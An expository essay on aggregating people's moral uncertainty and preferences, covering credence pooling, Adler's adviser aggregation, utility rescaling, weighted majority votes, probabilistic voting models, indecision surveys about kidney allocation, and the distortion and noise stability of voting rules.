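To pool credences, we have to decide whose to include. Barrett and Schmidt describe three ways for a government to take moral uncertainty into account. We can address arguments about what the government should do to one person at a time, using that person's own credences. We can use only credences that are rational to hold, which may cover a wide range but would exclude, for example, high confidence in a deeply racist view. Or we can treat the society as a collective agent with its own credences.

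For the collective approach, they leave open how to combine individual beliefs and whether to include everyone, only reasonable people, or only those making the decision. The answers can determine the result. In the A/B example, the average probability for A is 0.37 with Person 3 and 0.55 without. If we multiply people's probabilities instead of averaging them, the result for A is zero whatever the others think, because Person 3 gives A a probability of zero.

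Barrett and Schmidt examine the principle that governments should enforce a law only if they can justify it to every reasonable person. They conclude that moral uncertainty supports a strong presumption in favour of this principle, though very high stakes can override it. Their main example is a tax on meat. Someone with only 0.05 credence that factory farming is wrong should still find it disastrous in expectation, because it kills more than 100 billion animals a year. But someone who follows only their favourite moral theory may give animals no weight and object to the tax.

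Barrett and Schmidt are reluctant to let a government discount this objection because the person handles doubt badly. Many people seem to follow their favourite theory or option without thinking about it, and even philosophers have only recently considered the alternatives. If we counted only people who maximise expected choiceworthiness, the "public" would be a small minority made up mostly of academic philosophers. A government that pools everyone's credences and then maximises expected choiceworthiness excludes no one, but it replaces most people's way of handling doubt with one that few of them use.

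### Advisers who have already made up their minds

The opposite approach is to combine people only after they have thought everything through. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are whatever a community of idealised advisers would prefer. Michael Smith has argued that fully rational advisers would all agree. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what the moral facts would be if rational, well-informed and impartial advisers still disagreed.

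Adler's advisers supply rankings, which may have gaps, and no credences. He assumes that any combination of rankings is possible and that there are more than two options. He then requires four things:

- If every adviser strictly prefers x to y, x is morally better.
- If every adviser considers x at least as good as y, so does the collective ranking.
- All advisers count equally.
- The comparison between x and y depends only on how the advisers compare those two.

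The only rule that meets all four ranks x at least as good as y if and only if every adviser does. This extends Weymark's earlier result, in which a single dissenter can leave two options unranked, to advisers whose own rankings have gaps. So if the three people in the A/B example were Adler's advisers, and Persons 1 and 2 had settled on A, there would be no moral fact about how A compares with B.

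Majority voting becomes possible if we can rule out enough combinations of rankings. For instance, it is hard to believe that an idealised adviser would prefer torturing more babies to torturing fewer. But we are back to the unanimity rule if we also require the same pattern of preferences to always produce the same moral ranking, whatever the options are, and some comparable set of options allows every combination of rankings. To avoid that rule, we could let the comparison of two options depend on how advisers rank the others, as the Borda rule does, or we could use numbers that measure how strongly each adviser prefers one option to another. We can't use those numbers if we settle each adviser's view first and keep only the ranking.

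Adler gives advisers equal weight on the grounds that their preferences make up the moral facts. If the preferences were only evidence of those facts, some advisers might be better judges than others and deserve more weight. Anyone who pools credences by taking a simple average also needs a reason for weighting people equally.

### Credences that change with the context

So far, the credence in each theory has been the same for every option. Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue in *Accounting for Context* that credences should sometimes vary between options, because a theory may be a good guide to one action and a poor guide to another. They return to the firefighting robot, now in a hospital under a military blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin that might save many patients later, and the right room contains one unconscious patient.

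Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, gives the left room 1 and the right room 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't, gives them 4 and 3. The starting credences are 0.6 and 0.4. The robot is bad at predicting consequences, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the credence in any score that depends on such a prediction by 0.1. Only the two-level theory's score for the right room escapes this, because it comes from a simple rule about saving lives. They then rescale the credences for each room so that they add up to 1:

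| | Left room: credence | Left room: score | Right room: credence | Right room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer the left room. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the robot to prefer an option if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that the problem arises for any rule, such as maximising expected choiceworthiness, whose result can change when theories are given different credences for different actions, if the context can change those credences freely.

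They don't see this as a flaw, and compare it with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. For example, a university could admit a higher proportion of women than of men in every department and still admit a higher proportion of men overall, if women were more likely to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. If the two-level theory's score of 4 comes from an unreliable prediction, we should correct the score. The corrected score may well be below 3, and then that theory prefers the right room and the theories no longer agree. If it is still above 3, both theories still prefer the left room, so the robot has no reason to go right. Changing the weights instead lets the right room win because most of its score comes from the theory that gives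 higher scores.

Adjusting credences in this way also makes the order of the steps matter for expected choiceworthiness. Suppose one person is almost certain of act utilitarianism and another is almost certain of the two-level theory. The adjustment barely changes either person's credences, so both choose the left room. If we pool their credences first, each theory has a credence of 0.5. After the adjustment, the right room scores about 2.73 and the left room 2.5, so the group chooses the right room, which both members reject.

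### Choosing an order

The robot's original dilemma shows why we might want to settle each person's doubts first. In a town of 100 people, everyone might have 0.99 credence in the utilitarian theory and 0.01 in the deontological one, and follow their favourite theory. They would all want the robot to go left, but if the town pooled their credences and maximised expected choiceworthiness, it would send the robot right. The residents could reasonably complain that they had already considered their doubts and decided how to deal with them. A vote would respect that decision. It would also respect the decision of residents with the same credences who each maximise expected choiceworthiness, and would send the robot right by 100 votes to 0. Voting is also easier to organise, since most people can choose between two options but few can state their credences in moral theories.

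However, respecting someone's values doesn't always mean respecting their method for handling moral uncertainty. A person who follows the theory they find most likely might stop after seeing that the answer depends on how many versions of utilitarianism they distinguish. We can point this out and let them reconsider before they vote.

Settling first also discards information that the group may need. If Persons 1 and 2 each lower their probability for A from 0.51 to 0.49, the vote changes from 2–1 for A to 3–0 for B, while the pooled probability falls only from 0.34 to 0.33. Settling first can also make the group miss a good compromise. Suppose a hospital committee has to make Susan's decision, and half its members lean slightly towards each view about chimpanzees. If each member votes for the first choice of the view they favour, nobody votes to split the drug, even though splitting it is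 almost the best option on both views.

A group can keep much of the value of both orders by asking each person to score the options instead of voting, provided the scores share a common scale. People can then handle their own doubts as they see fit, and the group still learns how much each option matters to them. Without a common scale, pooling credences preserves more information than voting does, but the pooled figure makes most sense when everyone is unsure about the same question, such as whether wetlands matter for their own sake. If Persons 1 and 2 are unsure only about their own tastes, the pooled figure of 0.37 is not the probability of any single fact.

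## How much influence an undecided person should have

Votes and pooled credences also differ in how much influence they give to someone who can't decide. Suppose a person is 55% confident that A is worth 1 to them and B nothing, and 45% confident of the reverse. On average, A is worth 0.55 to them and B 0.45. A's lead of 0.1 is a tenth of the lead that someone sure of B gives to B, so it takes ten such undecided people to balance one person who is sure of B.

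A person with little influence over the choice between A and B may still have a lot of influence over other choices. If a compromise, C, is worth 0.8 to them whichever values are right, C leads A by 0.25 and B by 0.35, so they have more influence in favour of C.

### Rescaling before or after averaging

Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is at 0 and their best is at 1. If someone has several possible utility functions, we can rescale before or after averaging them. If we average first, rescaling turns (0.55, 0.45) into (1, 0), and the undecided person has as much influence as anyone else. If we rescale first, the average stays at (0.55, 0.45), because the possible functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) already run from 0 to 1. The forum post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* explains that the order matters because dividing each function by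 a different number and then averaging isn't the same as averaging and then dividing once.

One argument for rescaling first is that it gives more people what is better for them. Suppose three people are each 55% confident that A is better for them, and two are sure that B is. If we average first, A wins by 3 to 2. But the expected number of people for whom A is better is only 1.65, compared with 3.35 for B, and B wins if we rescale first. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) suggests reading a normalised utility as a person's certainty of liking an option. On that reading, stretching 0.55 to 1 would turn a slight leaning into certainty. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) also rescales first when people are unsure about facts. It adds up utilities that already have the same range, then applies the average of people's beliefs.

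However, rescaling first can override a person's own judgment. Suppose someone assigns probability 0.45 to A being better by 10 units and 0.55 to B being better by 1 unit. On average, they expect A to be better by 3.95 units. Rescaling shrinks the 10 units to 1, so B leads by 0.1. If everyone in the group has these doubts, the group chooses B although every member would choose A. This can't happen if we average first, because rescaling a person's averages never changes how they rank the options.

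We can avoid this by dividing all of a person's possible utility functions by the same number, such as the average gap between the best and worst options. In the A/B example, this gap is 5.95 for Persons 1 and 2, so each gives A a lead of 5.05/5.95, or about 0.85, and A beats B by 0.70 overall. But this method requires people to compare the stakes across their own possible values. It also still gives someone torn between two equally important possibilities only a tenth of the influence of someone who is sure.

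Whether that is unfair depends on what we want to equalise. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends rescaling to equal variance on the grounds that it gives every individual or theory an equal say. We have to average first to give individuals an equal say, and rescale first to give theories one. Rescaling first gives a person whose theories disagree less say than a person whose theories agree, so someone who thought hard about a question and came to doubt their first answer would lose influence to someone who never considered an alternative. That seems wrong if people have votes because they are members of the group, but reasonable if they have votes because of what they stand to gain. Karni and Weymark call it a normative judgment to treat utilities on a 0-to-1 scale as comparable between people, and choosing when to rescale is also a normative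 judgment.

A person's influence also depends on which options set the ends of the scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) derives two versions of relative utilitarianism by weakening different parts of Arrow's framework. The first uses the best and worst available options, while the second uses the best and worst of all possible options, including unavailable ones. In the kindergarten example, only the second can recommend saving the sick child, because its scale can include outcomes in which each of the other children dies, and an extra toy counts for very little by comparison.

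The second version also stops us from inflating a slight leaning. Suppose an unavailable option, Z, would certainly be worth −1 to our undecided person. If we average and then rescale, A leads B by 0.1/1.55, or about 0.06. For someone who is sure of A and dislikes Z just as much, A leads by 0.5. The undecided person now has about 13% of the sure person's influence, even though we averaged first.

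### When there is a right answer

If everyone is trying to answer the same question, people's influence should depend on how accurate they are. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and that voter *i* independently identifies the better one with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. Each vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by *p*<sub>i</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>), and each vote for B divides them by the same ratio. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so we should give each vote a weight of

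*w*<sub>i</sub> = ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>))

and choose the option with the greater total weight. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013) explain in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule has a lower chance of error. These log-odds weights rise much faster near certainty than the leads we get by averaging utilities of 0 and 1:

| Probability | Log-odds weight | Lead from averaging |
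|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1 |

One voter who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs five who are right 60% of the time, by 2.20 to 2.03. If the five all disagree with the one, the one is still right with probability 0.54. A sixth such opponent would reverse the result. With these weights, the original six voters choose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 77% if they have equal votes and settle ties with a coin toss.

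In practice we have to estimate people's accuracy. If we treated the share of right answers in a short record as a person's true accuracy, someone who had been right three times out of three would get unlimited weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious weight, the person's estimated accuracy minus one-half. This weight is proportional to the leads in the last column, so it gives a single outstanding expert too little influence.

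The answer changes if people are choosing what is best for themselves. Suppose one person is 90% confident that B suits them better, and five others are each 60% confident that A does, with equal amounts at stake. A's expected lead among the five is 5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1, and B's expected lead for the first person is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so A wins. The probabilities are the same as before, but the first person's confidence is no longer evidence about what suits the other five.

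When people's interests differ, the reason to give someone extra weight is that they have more at stake. Azrieli notes in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* that a utilitarian planner would then typically want to give people unequal votes.

Log-odds weights might suit the councillors if there is a fact about whether wetlands matter for their own sake. But the weights depend on how often each councillor is right, and we have no list of correct moral answers to check their records against. We can't use their confidence instead, because someone who is 90% confident isn't necessarily right 90% of the time.

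### Why political parties court undecided voters

Elections can give undecided people more influence than decided ones. *Balanced-budget redistribution as the outcome of political competition* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1987) studies two parties that compete by promising to move money between groups. People care about how much they can spend and about other differences between the parties. The parties know these other preferences only as probabilities, and each tries to maximise its expected lead in votes.

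Two groups are enough to show what happens. Let each member of group *k* have *c*<sub>k</sub> dollars to spend, and let *v*′(*c*<sub>k</sub>) be the extra utility they get from one more dollar. Let *f*<sub>k</sub> measure how much a small gain in utility raises the probability that they vote for the party offering it. Giving a dollar to each of the *n*<sub>1</sub> members of group 1 costs *n*<sub>1</sub> dollars and wins about *n*<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub>*v*′(*c*<sub>1</sub>) votes. The party therefore gains *f*<sub>1</sub>*v*′(*c*<sub>1</sub>) votes per dollar, whatever the size of the group. If group 2 offered more votes per dollar, the party would move money there, so in equilibrium

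*f*<sub>1</sub>*v*′(*c*<sub>1</sub>) = *f*<sub>2</sub>*v*′(*c*<sub>2</sub>).

This is also the condition for maximising a sum of utilities in which person *k* has weight *f*<sub>k</sub>. Both parties face the same problem, so they make the same promises.

Suppose the groups are the same size, everyone starts with $100, and utility is the logarithm of spending. Then *v*′(*c*) is 1/*c*, and spending is proportional to *f*. If voting probabilities follow the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, *f* equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is a person's probability of voting for a given party when both make the same promises. An undecided group with *p* = 0.5 has *f* = 0.25, and a loyal group with *p* = 0.9 has *f* = 0.09. Each undecided person ends up with about $147 and each loyal person with about $53. The loyal group gets less because one party already has most of its votes and the other is unlikely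 to win them.

Lindbeck and Weibull show that if the poor lean towards one party and the rich towards the other, both parties favour people in the middle, who can end up with the highest incomes after redistribution. Persson (2020) adds in *Political Economics II* that a group also gains influence if it has many informed voters or a high turnout.

In these models, "undecided" means undecided between parties, which is different from being unsure what matters. A voter torn about the wetland might respond strongly to a promised tax cut and hardly at all to a promise to drain the wetland. Parties would then court this voter with tax cuts and pay little attention to the voter's doubts about the wetland.

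If all groups are equally responsive, the weights are equal and the parties choose the policy that maximises total utility. Pivato objects to treating this as a utilitarian defence of elections, because such models tacitly make comparisons between people. They assume that the same gain in utility changes everyone's voting probability in the same way. Someone who came to care twice as much about everything, including money and the parties' other policies, would vote as before and get no extra weight. Duggan (2004), in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, says there is "no special moral basis" for comparing utilities in this way.

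The welfare formula also depends on how we model party loyalty. In Coughlin and Nitzan's version, loyalty multiplies utilities instead of adding to them, and the parties maximise the product of people's utilities. Taking logarithms turns this kind of model into the additive kind without changing how anyone votes. *Probabilistic Voting in the Spatial Model of Elections* (Banks and Duggan, 2005) uses this equivalence to derive a general result of this sort. Even if the models predict whom parties will favour, that doesn't show that undecided voters deserve more influence.

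### Pretending to be sure

If people lose influence by admitting doubt, they have a reason to hide it. When we rescale first, someone who is 55% confident of A can increase their influence tenfold by claiming to be certain. With log-odds weights, the same person could raise their weight from 0.20 to 4.60 by claiming to be 99% confident. Exaggerating is much more tempting when people's interests conflict than when everyone wants the group to find the same right answer. In the latter case, exaggerating makes the group more likely to get the answer wrong, which no one wants.

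If we average first and there are only two options, nobody gains by feigning certainty, because anyone with a preference already has full influence. With three or more options, people can still exaggerate by scoring a compromise lower than they think it deserves. The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no method of normalising utilities is immune to lying if it satisfies the Pareto principle and has no dictator.

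Nakada and colleagues describe two results about which rule gives the highest expected total utility in a vote between two options, when the rule must give people no reason to lie about how strongly they feel. Schmitz and Tröger found that it is simple majority rule if people look alike in advance, and Azrieli and Kim found that it is a weighted majority rule if they don't. Everyone who prefers A will give whatever report helps A most, so the group learns only which option each person prefers. An organiser can give less weight to people who are likely to be unsure, but has to set the weights using information from before the vote.

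Another approach is to let people reduce their own influence. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* shows that when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, majority rule maximises total utility in large elections, because people with more at stake are more likely to vote. Someone who expects the outcomes to be about equally good can stay at home, and nobody has to measure their doubts. But turnout is a poor measure of the stakes if voting is harder for one side, for instance because its supporters can't leave work.

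### Letting people answer "undecided"

Many surveys force people to choose. To see what this hides, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents. In the first study, 60 people had to choose a patient in each of 15 cases. Another 62 could also choose to flip a coin. For each case, the researchers identified the patient who received more votes, and then added up the results:

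| | More popular patient | Less popular patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | – |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The more popular patients received 83% of the votes when people had to choose. In the group that could choose a coin flip instead, these patients received 89% if we discard the coin flips and 77% if we count each one as half a vote for each patient. Both figures differ significantly from 83% (*p* < 0.01), although the test may overstate the evidence if it treats one person's 15 answers as independent.

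Discarding the coin flips and splitting them evenly leave the same margin between the patients, so neither gives an undecided person any influence over who wins. About 71% of the coin flips would have to go to the more popular patient to reproduce the forced choices. This suggests that many people who chose the coin leaned towards one patient, though less consistently than people who chose a patient.

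The second study tested possible reasons for choosing the coin. It had 132 people in each group, and each person compared 40 pairs of patients. McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of each person's answers and tested them on the other half. Among the 106 people who chose the coin at least once, these explanations fitted best:

| Reason for choosing the coin | People |
|---|---|
| The patients' claims are too similar | 29 |
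| Both patients have strong claims | 22 |
| The patients' claims are too different | 11 |
| Neither patient has a strong enough claim | 8 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A neural network, which doesn't explain why someone is undecided, fitted another 30 people best, and simpler baseline models fitted the remaining six. These numbers are rough because each person's model was fitted to only 20 answers. The third explanation is surprising, since we would expect people to choose easily when one claim is much stronger. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that everyone who answers "undecided" thinks the options are about equally good.

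Forcing a choice can also turn a trivial difference into a full vote. McElfresh and colleagues describe two patients who need a kidney and are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most flipped a coin when that was an option. Some may have wanted to avoid responsibility, while others may have thought a coin toss was fairer than deciding based on one drink a week.

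A survey could therefore offer separate answers for "their claims are equal", "I can't decide" and "this should be left to chance". The first adds nothing to either side, and the last is a vote for a lottery. People who can't decide could also say which way they lean and how confident they are, though they may again have a reason to exaggerate if the result affects them.

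## How much is lost when votes are noisy

Most organisers see only people's ballots, not their probabilities or utilities, and some ballots reflect mistakes, passing moods, or choices that people made only because the form required one. We can still compare how well voting rules do with such ballots by working out either how much total utility a rule could lose or how often random errors would change the winner.

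### Distortion

In the A/B example, A has an expected total value of 11 units for the three people, and B has 2.9. If the group counts fractional votes and picks B, the best available total is about 3.8 times what it gets (11/2.9). The distortion of a voting rule is the largest this ratio can be for any utilities that could lie behind the votes. A rule with a distortion of 4 always achieves at least a quarter of the best possible total.

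The classical results, which Alipour and Goyal review, assume that people rank options exactly by utility and that each person's utilities add up to 1. With *m* options, plurality then has a distortion of order *m*². At least 1/*m* of voters rank the winner first, and each of them gets a utility of at least 1/*m* from it, so its average utility is at least 1/*m*². No option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most *m*². No deterministic rule can achieve a lower order than *m*².

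The ratio has no upper bound under the Borda and Copeland rules. Suppose voters are split evenly between the three rankings in Ping and Stoyanovich's example, B-A-C-D, C-A-B-D and D-A-B-C. A again has the highest Borda score, and it also wins under Copeland because it beats every rival by two to one. But if each person gets nearly all their utility from their first choice, A is worth almost nothing to anyone, while B, C and D each average about one-third. The ratio grows without limit as A's utility approaches zero.

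This is a problem for using distortion to choose a voting rule. Plurality gets the best possible score and two rules that use the whole ballot get the worst, even though plurality ignores everything below first place and can let a less popular option win when similar options split the vote.

### Why noise reverses the order

Alipour and Goyal look at what happens when people vote according to the Plackett-Luce model, with every utility between 0 and 1. They prove that in a large electorate, neither the Borda rule nor the Copeland rule can have a distortion above

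β(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>) / (1 − e<sup>−β</sup>),

however many options there are. This is about 2.16 when β is 1 and 5.07 when β is 5. For larger β it is almost exactly β.

Suppose we add noise to the example with four options, with β = 5 and each person valuing their first choice at 1 and everything else at 0. People whose favourite is B rank B above A with probability 0.993. The other two-thirds value A and B equally at 0, so they split evenly, whereas without noise they all ranked A higher. A therefore loses to B with only 34% of the vote, and it loses to C and D in the same way.

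A noiseless ballot ranks A over B whether the voter prefers A strongly or only slightly. With Plackett-Luce noise, stronger preferences produce more consistent votes, so the size of a majority carries information about how strong people's preferences are. The Borda and Copeland rules both use pairwise majorities.

With two options, the winner W can have lower total utility than the loser B, but if β is 5, B can be at most about 2.5 times as good as W. The Plackett-Luce curve is steepest where people are nearly indifferent, with a slope of β/4, so W gains at most β/4 of a vote for each unit of utility it provides. The curve flattens as preferences get stronger, so B gains least per unit when one person gets the full unit. That person votes for B with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>), which is 0.493 above one half when β is 5. Dividing W's maximum gain of 1.25 by B's minimum gain of 0.493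 gives the limit of about 2.5, which is half the limit for Borda and Copeland.

An actual vote can come close to this. Suppose 19% of people get 1 unit from B and nothing from W, and the other 81% get 0.1 from W and nothing from B. With β at 5, W wins with 50.5% of the vote, although B's total is 2.3 times W's. Without noise, W would still win if 49% of people preferred B, and B's total would then be almost ten times W's.

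With more than two options, the Copeland winner, W, may lose to the best option, B, but only if some other option, Y, at least ties with B and W at least ties with Y. If Y is worth at least half as much as B, the two-option limit applies to W and Y, and the limit for W and B is at most twice as large. If Y is worth less than half as much as B, then B must get a clearly larger share of the votes against Y than an option worth nothing to anyone would. W does at least as well against Y as B does, so W can't be close to worthless, and the same slopes give the same limit.

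The bounds are nearly exact, since for large β both rules can have a distortion close to β. Maximal lotteries have about half that distortion, achieving the two-option limit with any number of options. Alipour and Goyal also prove that no deterministic rule can match maximal lotteries if it uses only pairwise majorities rounded to a fixed precision, since its distortion is at least about 5β/8 for large β. They leave open what the best deterministic rule could achieve.

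The theorem gives a better guarantee for noisier voting because it concerns very large electorates, in which random errors average out. This is no reason for a small group, such as a committee of seven, to want its members to vote more carelessly. If β is 1 and everyone gets 0.1 more from X than from Y, X's expected vote share is only 52.5%. It then takes about 2,200 voters to make X's victory 99% certain, whereas one voter would be enough without noise.

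### Rules that use only part of the ballot

Noise helps plurality much less. Suppose there are 100 options and β is 5. One option, W, has value 1 for 2% of people and value 0 for the rest, while each of the other 99 has value 1 for the remaining 98%. W's supporters put it first about 60% of the time, which gives it 1.2% of the first places. The other options get just under 1% each, so W wins, although each of them has 49 times as much total value. W would lose under Borda or Copeland, because about 97% of people would rank any given rival above it.

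| Rule | No noise, utilities adding up to 1 | Plackett-Luce noise, utilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | No bound | About β when β is large |
| Copeland | No bound | About β when β is large |
| Plurality | Order *m*² | At least about e<sup>β</sup>/2 − 1 or *m*/2 − 1, whichever is smaller |
| Random dictatorship | Order *m*<sup>1.5</sup> | Order *m* |
| Plurality veto | Order *m*² for one variant | At least β ln(*m*)/6, for a range of β |

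Random dictatorship does badly when people have different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much. Suppose there are 99 equal groups, each with its own favourite that is worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and everyone values one other option at 0.9. With very little noise, a random ballot almost always picks an option that only one group values, and the shared option is about 89 times as good on average. With more noise (β = 5), about 27% of ballots put the shared option first by mistake, and the ratio falls to 3.6.

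Plurality veto is meant to correct plurality's weakness. Each voter places a token on their top choice. The voters then take turns removing a token from whichever option they rank lowest among those that still have one, and the last option with a token wins. When votes are noisy, a good option can lose because too many voters rank it last by mistake. But Alipour and Goyal's lower bound of β ln(*m*)/6 exceeds β only with more than about 400 options. They give no upper bound, so plurality veto may be worse than Borda with fewer options, but their theorem doesn't show it.

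The two columns of the table also use different scales. Utilities that add up to 1 always lie between 0 and 1, so the upper bounds for Borda and Copeland hold on either scale, but the bad cases may not hold when each person's utilities must add up to 1. In the plurality example, the 98% could then give only 1/99 to each of the 99 options they like. Each of those options would average about 0.01 and W would average 0.02, so plurality would have chosen the best option. Whether W's victory is a bad or a good result depends on whether someone who likes 99 options gains as much from each as someone who likes only one.

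### Distances instead of utilities

Another version of distortion avoids this choice of scale by treating voters and candidates as points in a space, such as a map of political positions. The distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad that candidate is for the voter. Distortion is then the largest possible ratio of the winner's total distance from all voters to the lowest total for any candidate. The ratios are usually smaller in this version because two candidates who are close to the same voter are also close to each other, so no other voter can be much closer to one than to the other. Without noise, random dictatorship has a distortion of 3 and Copeland has a distortion of 5.

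Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, add noise that depends on relative distance. If a voter is at distance *d*<sub>A</sub> from A and *d*<sub>B</sub> from B, the voter ranks A higher with probability

1 / (1 + (*d*<sub>A</sub>/*d*<sub>B</sub>)<sup>θ</sup>).

A larger θ means less noise. If θ is 2 and B is twice as far away as A, the voter ranks A higher with probability 4/5, whether the distances are 1 and 2 or 100 and 200.

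| Rule | No noise | Noise with θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality veto | 3 | At least of order *m*<sup>1/3</sup> |
| Random dictatorship | 3 | At least 1 + √(*m* − 1)/2 |
| Copeland | 5 | At most 2 |
| Borda | 2*m* − 1 | Bounded by a constant |
| Plurality | 2*m* − 1 | Order *m* |

Random dictatorship does badly with noisy votes because the small chances of ranking each bad candidate first add up when there are many of them. Suppose every voter is at distance 1 from one candidate and distance 10 from 99 others. Each distant candidate is a hundredth as likely to come first as the near one, but together they get almost half of the first-place votes. The expected distance of a randomly drawn voter's favourite is then about 5.5 times that of the near candidate. Without noise, the draw would always pick the near candidate.

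When θ is 2, a candidate who gets at least half the vote against another has a total distance at most √2 times the other's. The Copeland winner is at most two such contests away from the best candidate, so its total distance is at most √2 × √2 = 2 times the best candidate's, which gives Copeland's limit. The Borda rule's improvement requires enough noise. If θ is 4, the rule's distortion grows with the square root of the number of candidates, and it approaches the noiseless result as θ increases further.

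Noise can also affect the information people use to decide how to vote. Under approval voting, for example, voters must decide how far down their ranking to approve. In *A Constant Metric Distortion Protocol for Approval Voting Given Plurality Polls*, Frank and Peters (2026) suggest using a poll of first choices. Each voter approves candidates in order of preference until the approved candidates together have at least a share *k* of the first choices in the poll. With accurate ballots and an accurate poll, the distortion is at most 4.24 if *k* is about 0.38.

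If the poll is wrong, the guarantee gets worse gradually. Let ε be the largest error in the poll's combined share for any group of candidates at the top of some voter's ranking. The distortion is then at most the larger of

(2 − *k*)/*k* and (3 − *k* − ε)/(1 − *k* − ε).

With *k* at 0.38, an error of 0.05 raises the limit to about 4.5, and an error of 0.1 raises it to about 4.9. With a million voters and ten candidates, a random sample of about 4,000 people is enough to keep the error below 0.05 with 95% probability. This covers random sampling error, but not a poll that systematically misses one side's supporters, and it assumes that voters follow the instructions honestly.

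### How much the bounds tell us

Distortion describes the worst case, which may be rare. Alipour and Goyal's bad case for Copeland has three options in a cycle and a tie-breaking order that favours the worst of them. If a Condorcet winner exists, Copeland elects it, and it either is the best option or beats the best option directly. The two-option limit on distortion therefore applies, which is 2.5 instead of 5.07 when β is 5. A rule with a poor worst case can also do well on average, so someone who knows roughly what kinds of preferences to expect should simulate them.

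A ratio can also make a trivial loss look enormous. Suppose one of 100 options is worth 0.01 to everyone and the rest are worth nothing. If β is 5, random dictatorship picks the good option only about 1% of the time, so the ratio is about 95, yet nobody loses more than 0.01. Alipour and Goyal acknowledge that voters in the model respond to differences in utility, while distortion measures ratios. Ratios also depend on where we set zero. Adding 10 to each person's utility for both options in the A/B example lowers the ratio from 3.8 to 1.2, though A still leads by 8.1.

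An organiser can apply the Borda and Copeland rules without knowing β, but the guarantee depends on β and on everyone having the same β. People who favour B might vote more erratically than people who favour W, perhaps because the ballot isn't in their first language. Suppose 34% of people get 1 unit from B and have a β of 1, while the other 66% get 0.1 from W and have a β of 5. W wins with 50.2% of the vote, although B's total is more than five times as high. With two options, the limit on this ratio would be 2.5 if everyone had a β of 5 and 1.08 if everyone had a β of 1, so unequal noise can do more harm than either level of noise would if everyone had it.

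Most importantly, people must make fewer mistakes when they care more. In the Mallows model, errors depend only on the positions of options in a person's ranking, and Goyal and Sarmasarkar exclude the model because it ignores relative distance. Under Mallows noise, the voters with rankings B-A-C-D, C-A-B-D and D-A-B-C would still give A a majority over every rival, even if A were worth nothing to anyone. Borda and Copeland would therefore again have no bound. Si's hard-to-compare insurance plans raise the same problem, because a narrow majority for one of them doesn't show that little is at stake.

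### How often noise changes a majority decision

A group may care less about the size of a possible loss than about whether the result would survive a recount, or a second vote next week. Suppose many people vote between two options, each person is equally likely to favour either, and each ballot independently has a 5% chance of recording the wrong choice. The majority result then changes about 14% of the time. For large electorates, *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) gives the probability that the result stays the same as

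1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is the correlation between the intended and recorded votes. If ballots flip with probability 0.05, ρ is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9.

We can picture the intended and recorded margins as two directions at an angle whose cosine is ρ. If ρ is 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees. The chance that the two margins give different winners is this angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 14%.

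| Chance that each ballot is wrong | Chance that the result changes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 45% | 47% |

When errors are rare, the chance of a changed result is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so halving that chance requires cutting the error rate to a quarter. The last row applies to people as unsure as Persons 1 and 2. If everyone in a large, evenly split group is 55% sure which option they prefer and votes for it, and each person later resolves their doubts independently, a vote on their settled preferences would give a different result 47% of the time.

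Some rules are more stable than majority rule. Under a dictatorship, only an error on the dictator's own ballot matters, so the result changes just 5% of the time, and under a rule that always chooses A, it never changes. The Majority is Stablest theorem, which *Noise stability of functions with low influences* proves in a general form, excludes both by considering only rules that give the two options equal chances before the vote and give each person only a small influence over the result. No such rule can be noticeably more stable than majority rule, and any advantage shrinks to zero as the largest individual influence does. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) adds that any such rule that is nearly as stable as majority rule must be close to a weighted majority rule.

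Voting in two stages can make the result more sensitive to wrong ballots. Suppose a country has many districts of equal size, each with many voters, and the option that wins the most districts wins overall. If 5% of ballots are wrong, each district's result has a 14% chance of changing. Treating the districts as voters and applying the formula again gives a 25% chance that the national result changes, compared with 14% for a single national majority vote.

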